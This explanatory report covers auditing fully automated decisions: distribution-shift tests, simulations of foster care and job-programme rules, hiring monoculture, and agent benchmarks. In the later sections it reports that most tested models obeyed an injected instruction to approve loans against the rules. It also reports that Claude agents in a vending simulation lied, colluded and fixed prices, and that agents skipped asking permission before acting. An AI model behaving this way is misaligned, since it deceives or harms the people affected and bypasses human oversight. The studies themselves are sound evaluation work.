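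The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only those random numbers. Scores varied more between models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Only 287 photographs came from the unfamiliar camera, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth.

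In another experiment, 15 models predicted kidney injury from the records of American veterans and scored within about two points of one another on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models became less accurate, and their scores spread further apart. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the method used to train it. An office that retrains its software therefore has to repeat the test.

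The worst-case measure can sometimes distinguish such models before the new cases arrive. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared models that identify land use in satellite images. Three correctly classified 61 percent of images from the years up to 2013. The one based on OpenAI's CLIP scored best of the three on the worst-case measure, calculated from those images alone. On images from 2016 to 2018, that model got 56 percent right, compared with 53 percent for the other two. For Africa, the figures were 38 percent against 33 and 31. A fourth model had the best average score on the older images by the usual training measure but classified the fewest later images correctly.

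### Results from 2025 and 2026

Underspecification remains a concern in medicine. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, examines whether adding clinicians' experience to a model can reduce the problem. Other recent studies test tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from many data tables and can then use labelled examples from a new table, such as past claims, to make predictions without further training.

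In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on data about credit repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. The models received examples from one population and made predictions for another, such as voters in the American South. Their scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the kind of ranking measure that researchers also use for pretrial risk tools. Scores fell most when the two populations of children differed in household poverty level. Loza and colleagues conclude that all the models got worse, although their breakdown by training method includes a few slight improvements.

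Models that did better on familiar cases also tended to do better on unfamiliar ones, so ordinary tests are still useful for comparing clearly different models. But a ranking score cannot show whether an office's fixed threshold still works, and a model can do well on average and still fail for one group.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, demonstrated the second problem in a simulation with four groups. Two groups supplied 90 percent of the training examples, but all four were equally common in the test. TabPFN-3, a current tabular model, averaged about 66 percent accuracy across the groups and about 31 percent in the worst one. For a typical case from a small group, only 23 percent of the weight behind the prediction came from examples in the same group, compared with 97 percent for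 the large groups.

Kim and colleagues raised the 23 percent to 56 percent and reduced the loss of accuracy in the worst-off group by adjusting 0.016 percent of the model's parameters. They also report gains on real datasets. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), an earlier study of patient data, found no method that consistently improved results for the worst-off group. An office should therefore test such a repair on its own cases.

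Some changes to the cases have almost no effect on the decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) gave eight language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, written rules for deciding loans, medical triage and grade appeals. In one case, the applicant's credit score was 672 and the rules required 680. The researchers added either an emotional hardship story or an irrelevant passage of similar length. Across the cases, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4.

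When the researchers changed a relevant fact, such as the credit score, the models responded correctly 82 percent of the time, so they were not giving fixed answers. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on documentation. But seven of the eight models followed an inserted instruction to approve the application regardless of the rules. The stories contained nothing relevant to the decision, so the experiment did not test whether a model would detect an important fact that a claimant's letter mentioned but the rules did not cover.

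### Unusual cases without a reviewer

Reviewers matter most when the cases change, because they might refer an unusual case to a specialist or telephone the claimant. Suppose that caseworkers in the housing office used to take over all claims from people with short jobs and decided only 10 percent of them wrongly. Removing the caseworkers raises the overall error rate from 6 to 7.5 percent. After the factory closes, removing them raises it from about 6.8 to 14.3 percent. A comparison based on last year's claims would have estimated the increase at 1.5 percentage points instead of 7.5.

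The caseworkers would also have to handle 250 of every 1,000 claims instead of 50. If they could manage only 100, the error rate would be about 11.3 percent, still three percentage points lower than with the software alone. An auditor who assumes that reviewers can handle any number of unusual cases will overstate how much removing them would raise the error rate.

This calculation also assumes that caseworkers recognise the difficult cases and decide them better than the software does. The call workers in Allegheny County did so for many of the faulty scores they saw, but they could look up the correct records. Caseworkers may make as many errors as the software on unfamiliar cases, so the auditor needs to measure how well both perform on the same cases.

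Removing people can also change the data the software receives. D'Amour and colleagues describe software for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. If patients reach the software before they see a doctor, there will be no marks, and the software will lose information that made it look accurate. An auditor can check for this problem by deleting traces of human judgement, such as referrals and handwritten notes, from old records and running the software on them again.

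### How severe a change to test

The auditor chooses the size of the group in a worst-case test, so the test can be criticized as arbitrary, but there are sometimes practical reasons for the choice. In the warfarin study, Li, Namkoong and Xia wanted good results for patients aged 50 and over of every race. The smallest such group made up about 5 percent of the data, so they used that share.

A worst case can also be too pessimistic, because it can group real patients in a way that no hospital would produce. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which doctors decide which patients to test. As the group shrinks, the worst case becomes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. If a real hospital tests 30 percent of its healthy patients and fails to test 30 percent of its sick ones, an auditor looking for the worst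 30 percent of patients can fill the group with only tested healthy patients and untested sick ones, keeping the usual ratio of healthy to sick.

The paper proposes limiting the search to plausible changes, such as a modest rise in testing rates. This makes the result more realistic, but somebody has to decide what is plausible. A pessimistic estimate can also be accurate. At the second hospital in the sepsis study, the software did about as badly as the worst-case estimate.

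Some groups' outcomes are also harder for anyone to predict than others'. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* identifies this as a difficulty in defining the worst case. The 40 percent error rate for people with short jobs might reflect poor software or paperwork so incomplete that caseworkers would do no better. Without a baseline for the same group, the auditor cannot tell whether full delegation caused the harm.

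Auditors can avoid choosing a severity by running a reverse stress test and reporting the severity at which the system fails. Suppose the housing office will accept an error rate of up to 20 percent. The worst-case measure reaches 20 percent for groups making up 15 percent of claims, so the office can promise that no group of at least that size has an error rate above 20 percent.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, instead look for the smallest change in the whole population that would push the average error past the limit. They measure the size of the change by

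D = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*),

where *p* is a group's present share and *q* is its new share. In the housing office, the smallest such change would reduce salaried people from 80 to about 46 percent of claims and the self-employed from 15 to 13 percent. People with short jobs would rise from 5 to 41 percent. The value of D is about 0.59, which means little to most readers, but a manager can judge whether people with short jobs might ever file 41 percent of claims.

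*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes this kind of measure as easier to interpret than one that requires a fixed severity. The measure still involves an arbitrary choice of how to define the size of a change. The worst 15 percent of claims and the population that minimises D both have an error rate of 20 percent, but the first includes no salaried people and the second is nearly half salaried, because the two methods define that size differently.

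Namkoong and colleagues tested their measure on survey data about low-income Americans. Three models, built as if in 2015, predicted whether a person had recently visited a doctor, and all had error rates of about 15 percent. With an error limit of 44 percent, the model with the lowest ordinary error needed the smallest change to reach the limit, with a D of 0.64. Its performance fell substantially in later years because it relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. The other two models scored 0.71 and 0.97 but performed about equally well later, so the measure identified the fragile model but did not reliably rank the others.

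An office that monitors only how different its new cases look can also miss a harmful change. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two traffic-forecasting models on nine changes, such as the change from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the forecasts were as good as before or better. In one dataset, the change that was smallest by standard statistical measures raised the models' error by up to 29 percent.

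This is partly because the models adjust for the recent average and spread of traffic before forecasting. If every reading rises by an amount *b*, the forecast also rises by *b* and the error stays the same, however large *b* is. A change in the daily pattern can look small in the overall figures and still spoil the forecast. The study covers forecasts rather than decisions about people, but software that decides claims can also be unaffected by large differences and sensitive to small ones.

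The value of D avoids part of this problem because it accounts for the software's errors, but in the housing office it covers only changes in the mix of existing groups. If the government changed the income limit, the office could exceed its 20 percent limit with the same claimants as before.

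## Simulating what follows when one system decides every case

An auditor who replays or reweights past cases treats those cases as fixed, but software that decides every case changes later cases. Someone who is refused a training course may stay unemployed for longer and come back with a weaker record. Refusals also leave gaps in the data later used to train the software. And if every employer uses the same software, an applicant it rejects may be rejected by all of them. Past records don't show these effects, because many different people made the decisions behind them. Researchers therefore study the effects with simulations that follow real or invented people through a series of decisions and calculate the consequences.

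### How a decision affects later cases

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback into five kinds. A decision can affect who turns up next, the people themselves, their recorded features, their outcomes, or the data for the next model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates the effect on data with a lender that uses a model to approve loans and later has records only of the loans it approved.

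Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. Its software estimates that self-employed applicants have a 70 percent chance, although 85 percent of them would repay. When loan officers review the decisions, they lend to some self-employed people, and the repayments show that the estimate is too low. Under full delegation, no self-employed applicant gets a loan, so the lender has no new repayment records to correct the estimate when it retrains the software.

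The opposite error, overestimating repayment, tends to correct itself. If the software estimated 85 percent for a group in which only 70 percent would repay, the lender would approve the loans, see the defaults and learn the true rate. Full delegation therefore tends to remove errors that are too lenient and preserve those that are too harsh. The lender may not notice the errors that remain, because the falling default rate makes the software appear to be working well.

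*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically and finds that retraining a model only on accepted people can steer it towards the wrong goal. One remedy is to approve a few applicants at random. In the example, 50 random loans to self-employed people would usually show that 70 percent is too low.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a feedback loop between language models and human behaviour. If people follow a language model's advice, the model influences their decisions before anyone records them. Developers can filter machine-written text out of the next model's training data, but they would still be training it on human behaviour that the previous model had influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno present this as a risk to investigate, since there is little evidence of how often people rely on such advice without checking it.

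### Foster care in New York State

*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) examines what would happen if a model decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The model is based on the Allegheny County tool but has "complete autonomy" over this first decision, known as screening in. The simulation fully delegates only this step, and people still decide whether an investigation confirms the report.

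Each simulated month, people report children, the model or the workers choose which reports to investigate, and investigators confirm some of those. The simulation skips the judge's decision and sends every child with a confirmed report into foster care. It takes the number of children entering care and the length of their stays from federal records for 2000 to 2017. The stays fell into two groups, short and long. Among white children who entered at age ten, the median short stay was 10 days and the median long stay was 680 days. For Black children of the same age, the figures were 9 and 804 days. The study left out children of other races because there was too little data on them.

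The records cover only children in care, so Du and colleagues had to assume how many reports workers turned away. Their default assumption is that workers screen in 70 percent of reports about children who would have a long stay, and investigators confirm 70 percent of those. For children who would have a short stay, both rates are 10 percent. Under these assumptions, there are about 204 reports for every 100 children who enter care for a long stay, and 10,000 for every 100 who enter for a short one.

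Du and colleagues then trained a model on invented profiles of these children to predict who would enter care, and let it replace the workers for a year. They varied how easily the model could tell long-stay children from short-stay ones. They also varied how many Black children were reported without good reason, by lowering the workers' screening rate for short-stay Black children from 10 to 8 or 6 percent. At 6 percent, there are about 16,700 reports for every 100 of these children who enter care.

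The model increased the number of children in care regardless of how easy it was to tell the two groups apart. This conflicts with a 2018 federal law that gives states financial incentives to keep children with their families. The increase was greatest, and racial disparities in long stays widened, when the model could easily distinguish the groups. When the groups were hard to distinguish, more children entered care for short stays and the racial disparity among them grew. More unwarranted reports of Black children also increased the number of short stays and the racial disparity among them.

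Under the assumed rates, a more accurate model would put more children in care. Out of 100 reports about long-stay children, workers screen in 70 and investigators confirm 49, or 70 percent of those. A model that identifies all of these children screens in all 100. If investigators still confirm 70 percent, 70 children enter care, an increase of 43 percent.

The increase therefore depends on investigators confirming the extra reports as often as the others. Workers may have had good reasons to turn those 30 reports away. If investigators confirmed only three of them, 52 children would enter care, an increase of 6 percent. Du and colleagues acknowledge that screening in more children could lower the confirmation rate. Their simulation shows one way better predictions could work against the law's aim, but it is weak evidence of how many more New York children would enter care.

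### The same risk scores under two rules

The effect of a model also depends on what an agency does with its predictions. Several employment agencies use software to predict who will become long-term unemployed. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) compares two approaches. The Flemish agency has used risk scores to help caseworkers decide whom to contact, starting with those at highest risk. The Austrian agency planned to concentrate support on people with middling prospects. Supporters of the plan argued that training would make little difference to people with very good or very poor prospects.

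Zezulka and Genin built a toy model that fully automates a simple version of each approach. Half the people in it are women. Caring responsibilities affect 60 percent of women and 20 percent of everyone else, and a fifth of each group is highly educated. A person's chance of long-term unemployment is

0.5 + 0.3*C* − 0.2*E* − 0.2*P*,

where *C*, *E* and *P* equal 1 if the person has caring responsibilities, is highly educated or gets a place on a training programme, and 0 otherwise. Gender has no effect of its own. The agency has places for 40 percent of people and initially hands them out at random. The average chance for women is therefore 0.5 + 0.18 − 0.04 − 0.08 = 0.56, and for everyone else it is 0.44.

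| Allocation of places | Women long-term unemployed | Everyone else | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 44% | 12 |
| Flemish-style: highest risk | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| Austrian-style: middle risk | 58% | 41% | 17 |

The Flemish-style rule gives every place to someone with caring responsibilities, so 60 percent of women get a place, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The Austrian-style rule excludes the 48 percent of women who have caring responsibilities and little education, because their risk is too high. As a result, only about 29 percent of women get a place, compared with 56 percent of everyone else.

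Part of the 17-point gap arises because men with caring responsibilities and little education remain eligible. They face the same true risk as the excluded women, but their scores fall on the other side of the cut-off. If the rule excluded these men too and shared the 40 percent of places among those still eligible, the gap would be about 15 points. Most of the widening therefore comes from excluding people at high risk.

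Ordinary fairness measures would not show the difference between the two rules. They are calculated from the predictions, for example by comparing women's and men's scores or how often the software is wrong for each group. Both rules use the same scores, so these measures are the same for both. The gap changes only after the agency hands out the places.

In the toy model, the overall rate of long-term unemployment is also slightly lower under the Austrian-style rule, at 49 percent instead of 50, because the rule fills slightly more programme places, enough for about 43 percent of people. The difference does not reflect better targeting, since the programme helps everyone equally in the model.

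### The rules applied to Swiss records

To predict the effect of a rule from real records, Zezulka and Genin use the formula

P_new(*Y* | *a*) = Σ P_old(*Y* | *a*, *x*, *d*) × P_old(*x* | *a*) × P_new(*d* | *a*, *x*).

Here *Y* is long-term unemployment, *a* is gender, *x* is the person's other recorded features and *d* is the programme they join, if any. The sum runs over every combination of features and programme. The first two terms come from past records, and the third comes from the proposed rule. Full delegation makes the third term easier to specify because no caseworker can depart from the rule.

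The formula assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both past placements and their results, and that each programme has already had participants similar to the people the rule would offer it to. It also assumes that the programmes will keep working as well as before. Zezulka and Genin note that these assumptions could fail in a recession, or if a programme helps some people at others' expense.

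In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) applied the method to 64,296 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. They built their models on half of the records and ran the simulation on the other half. The actual rate of long-term unemployment was 43.6 percent for women and 39.7 percent for men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. In the simulation, software ranks people by risk and fills programme places in that order. The table shows the version in which each person joins the available programme with the greatest predicted benefit.

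| Rule | Gender gap at existing programme sizes | Gender gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish-style | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Austrian-style | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Flemish-style with a fairness constraint | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

The choice between the Flemish-style and Austrian-style rules matters far less with the Swiss records than in the toy model, where it changed the gap by 13 points. This is partly because the most effective Swiss programmes were small, and partly because this version of the Austrian-style rule puts high-risk people at the back of the queue instead of excluding them. At existing programme sizes, both rules produce the same overall rate of long-term unemployment, 38.6 percent, so the Swiss records do not support the claim that concentrating on people with middling prospects is more efficient.

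The fairness constraint, known as equality of opportunity, made more difference. It requires the software to identify equal shares of the women and men who will become long-term unemployed. Without it, women receive higher scores on average and therefore more places on effective programmes. With it, their scores are closer to men's. When there are five times as many places, the constraint raises long-term unemployment among women from 35.1 to 36.2 percent and lowers it among men from 34.2 to 33.2 percent. The constraint is meant to protect women, but it leaves them worse off in this setting because a high score brings help. Lower scores would benefit them if a high score led to a fraud investigation.

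The predicted improvements are less certain than the effect of the constraint. Choosing the best programme for each person lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with choosing one at random. The study does not account for uncertainty in the individual predictions, so part of this gain may come from the winner's curse, which can affect replays of programme allocation. The figures for five times as many places also depend on the courses working as well at that scale.

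### How much the assumptions decide

Zezulka and Genin assume in both studies that there is no feedback. They concede that this assumption is strictly false, because placements affect the work records of people who find jobs and later lose them. They hope the effect is small, since far more people are employed than unemployed.

An auditor can test how much this omission matters by adding feedback to the toy model. Suppose that the gap has settled at 12 points under random allocation, and that each additional point in one year's gap adds *k* points to the next year's, because women who were unemployed for longer return with weaker records. The Austrian-style rule adds 5 points in the first year, so the gap eventually reaches

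12 + 5/(1 − *k*).

The Flemish-style rule removes 8 points in the first year, and the gap eventually reaches 12 − 8/(1 − *k*).

| Strength of feedback (*k*) | Eventual gap, Austrian-style | Eventual gap, Flemish-style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 points | 4 points |
| 0.2 | about 18 points | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 22 points | −4 points |

A negative gap means that women do better than everyone else. For any *k* between 0 and 1, the Austrian-style rule widens the original gap and the Flemish-style rule narrows or reverses it. The auditor can therefore be more confident about the direction of each effect than about its size. The direction still depends on assumptions that this test does not vary, such as the assumption that the programme helps everyone equally.

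Modellers can also check a simulation against events they did not use to build it. Du and colleagues used records up to 2017 to forecast the number of children in foster care each month in 2018. For both Black and white children, the correlation between the forecast and actual numbers was 0.98, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. For the share of children in care who were Black, the correlation was 0.78.

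This supports the part of the simulation that follows children through foster care under human decisions, but it does not test the assumptions about screening. Du and colleagues calculated the number of reports by working backwards from the number of children who entered care, so any screening rate would have produced the same forecast for 2018. The model's effect depends heavily on the screening rate. To check the rate, the researchers would need records of the reports that workers turned away, which are not in the federal data.

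Zezulka and Genin recommend that an agency introducing software assign some course places at random, so that it can later measure the policy's effects and compare them with the predictions. Random assignment would also show whether the courses still work as they expand.

### When every employer uses the same system

Delegation by many organisations can have effects that no single organisation would notice. Suppose 100,000 people apply to the same five employers, and each employer rejects 20 percent of them. If the employers decide independently, all five reject about 32 people (0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent). If they share one system that gives each applicant the same answer at every employer, all five reject the same 20,000 people. Researchers call reliance on one system, or on very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture.

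Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that the calculation assumes each employer will hire everyone above a fixed score. The five independent employers would then hire 99,968 people between them, while the employers with a shared system would hire 80,000, so the comparison assumes almost 20,000 more jobs in the independent case. If there are 80,000 jobs in both cases, 20,000 people go without one whether or not the employers share a system. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list, so rejection by one employer need not mean rejection by all.

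This objection is strong against using the arithmetic to predict unemployment, but weaker for loans or welfare benefits, where approving one person does not necessarily mean rejecting another. If every lender used the same harsh estimate for the self-employed, a larger number of creditworthy people could go without a loan.

Hedden and Raghavan consider hiring with no human involvement, reasoning that if this extreme case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. They take the objection that a shared system wastes information more seriously. In their model, two employers hire one after the other, and each would choose a shared ranking because it is more accurate than the employer's own. Yet the two can hire better people on average by using their own rankings, because a mistake in the shared ranking affects both choices. Combining several systems into one could solve this problem,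 but they are unsure whether that is practical.

### Evidence of shared rejection

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured shared rejection in data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company uses 555 models, some for more than one position, to decide whether to recommend each applicant. Employers make the final decision, but each position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so the study treats a missing recommendation as a rejection.

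Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3 percent would have been rejected for all four positions and about 0.02 percent for all ten. The study's own comparison, which allows rejection rates to differ between positions, also found more shared rejection than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 percent represents about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

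One possible cause of the shared rejections is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can affect many applications. But some applicants may have been a poor fit for every position they chose, and the study has no independent measure of their ability. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Shared rejections there were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be similarly appealing, which gave the firms little reason to agree on whom to reject, so the comparison cannot show how much of the shared rejection at pymetrics came from using one vendor.

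Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. The models always produce the same output for the same game results, so the researchers could run all 495 models on 939 applicants, including for positions those people had never applied to. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then drew positions at random from those each person might plausibly consider, based on where similar applicants had applied. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. This simulation relies less on assumptions than the foster-care one because the real models made every recommendation. Its main assumption is about where people would apply.

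Using different vendors does not guarantee independent decisions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten fairly small language models from different developers by having each model repeatedly choose which of two invented applicants to interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. About 1 percent of applicants would be excluded if each model independently had an even chance of preferring either applicant, compared with about 50 percent if all ten models were identical.

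The actual figure was 5.6 percent for early versions of the models and 17.3 percent after their developers had trained them further to be useful assistants. The later versions gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job, so part of their agreement probably reflects better judgement. The models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones, although the researchers had given both groups the same skills and work histories. These percentages do not measure how many people would fail to find work, because each excluded applicant lost to the same rival every time and might have beaten someone else.

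## Language-model agents left to decide alone

The language model that researchers ran on the Dane County bail cases read a fixed set of facts and gave one answer per person. A language-model agent instead chooses its own steps and acts through tools. In a benefits office, it might look up a file, email the claimant, wait for a reply and send a payment before anyone sees a result. To find out what an agent would do unsupervised, an auditor has to test a sequence of choices, each of which affects the next.

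Errors accumulate when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent handles each claim in 50 steps and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes about 61 percent of claims without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰). A supervisor who catches and repairs four mistakes in five would raise that to about 90 percent. Real mistakes are seldom independent. An agent may notice and fix an error itself, or it may copy a wrong date into every later step.

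Some mistakes are impossible to undo. An agent can correct a draft letter, but it may not be able to recover a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account. An auditor therefore needs to record how many errors the agent made and which of them were reversible.

Replaying past cases works badly for agents. If an official telephoned a claimant and the agent would have sent a letter, the records don't show how the claimant would have answered the letter, so the auditor has to guess everything that follows. The auditor also can't list every case in advance, because the agent's own actions create new ones. Researchers instead use written dilemmas, where the model's answer has no consequences, or simulated worlds, where software works out the consequences. They also run live trials with real people and money, which are more realistic but much harder to control or repeat.

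### Nuclear crises on paper

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tests eight American and Chinese models on 151 written scenarios, 76 of which involve a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. The model recommends one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model answered every question five times, with the options shuffled each time. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the benchmark is more relevant to models that might advise on that decision than to models that would make it alone.

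In the results, published in August 2026, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to the crisis scenarios. The models chose threats in between 8 and 22 percent of their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so most often, at 1.9 percent, although it was also the model that most often chose not to escalate.

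When given the same crisis prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. The share ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Under full delegation, whichever answer the model happens to give becomes the decision. If a model threatens nuclear force in one run out of five, the chance that it does so at least once in ten such crises is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An organisation could ask the model several times and refer any disagreement between the answers to a person, but full delegation removes that person. It could instead adopt the most common answer, but a consistent answer is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

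The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences in the answers may be appropriate. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

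The fixed options make the answers easy to count but leave out much of what a government could do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. No human experts answered the same questions, so the study has no baseline for judging whether the models threaten too readily. The study is good evidence that one run is not enough to assess a model, but weaker evidence of how an agent would handle a crisis in which it could consult allies or send private messages.

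### Judging that one should ask, and asking

An agent that recognises the limits of its authority can stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 156 short scenarios about everyday work such as managing files, calendars and purchases. Each scenario describes an instruction and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one detail. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a file to the bin, where the user can recover it, or deletes it permanently.

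The October 2026 study covers ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Pochampally first asked them to judge the proposed actions, then gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to complete with simulated tools. During these tasks, the models could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often when it had to do the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 percent of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0 and 6.7 percent.

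Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the study's human annotators more often than any other model, and it was the least likely to approve actions that they would have stopped. An auditor who relied on these judgements would have wrongly picked it as the cautious model.

The cause of the gap is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second test, the models did not see the proposed action, had to construct their own, and received no reminder about permission. A model that chose a gentler action would have had less reason to ask permission, but this probably explains only part of the gap, because the models used the proposed tool in 60 to 84 percent of tasks. Two reviewers checked a sample of those tool calls and estimated that about 95 percent carried out the intended action.

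Pochampally also came close to removing the reviewer's judgement by having an automatic reply tell the agent to go ahead whenever a task ended with a question. Of 120 questions that a simple yes could answer, 117 led to the action. The other 107 offered alternatives, asked about timing or requested information, and only 65 of them led to the action. An office that replaced its staff with automatic approval would therefore still need a fallback for agents that lack information.

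The three models that Pochampally tested did better when a written policy determined the right decision, scoring between 97.3 and 100 percent. Their few errors were unnecessary questions. An office can therefore reduce the risk by writing down which actions need approval, though only for situations somebody has foreseen.

The scores for unclear situations need more caution. Three computer-science students supplied the human judgements, and they often disagreed. A crude keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios matched the students' majority view more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act also varied by 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent wordings of the questions, compared with 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

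### A fishery that cannot feed everyone

Simulated worlds let researchers follow the consequences of an agent's choices. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. After each round, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, with no human approval.

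In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56. If five agents take the 35 units they need from a full lake, 21 remain and double to 42. After another catch of 35, 7 remain and double to 14, less than half of what the group needs. Four agents would take 28 and leave 28, which would double to 56 and refill the lake. The group therefore has to build up savings beforehand, remove a member or let someone starve.

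The table shows how often the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, in the results from September 2026. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models. Voting to remove a member does not count as starvation.

| Supply of fish | Agents cannot make laws | Agents can make laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

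Even the improvement with ample fish is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons.

When there were too few fish, agents often proposed laws that would remove a member but rarely passed them. To find out why, Rehm put versions of the same law to further votes. Approval was 8 percent when a preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 percent when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Giving voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most described the removal in their own words. In another test, changing one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent.

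These results suggest that an auditor should test both the agents and the forms and summaries that present choices to them. The choice of measure matters here too, because the success rate doesn't show whether a group kept all its members. When there were too few fish, longer reasoning and a starting reserve each raised the success rate to 27.5 percent. But all 11 successful groups of longer-reasoning agents had removed members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five.

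Simulated businesses raise a similar problem, because an auditor who checked only the bank balance would count runs that involved lying or collusion as successes. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the evaluation company Andon Labs, agents run a simulated vending machine for a year. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs. In a version with competing agents, it also organised price-fixing and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) shares a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded while achieving the best result in July 2026.

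### The shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded the agent to sell them metal cubes well below cost. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's other agents at that time had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

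Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase in a December update. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The newer models do not account for all of the improvement, because Anthropic had also given the agent better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent's task had also become easier because employees were growing tired of pressing for discounts.

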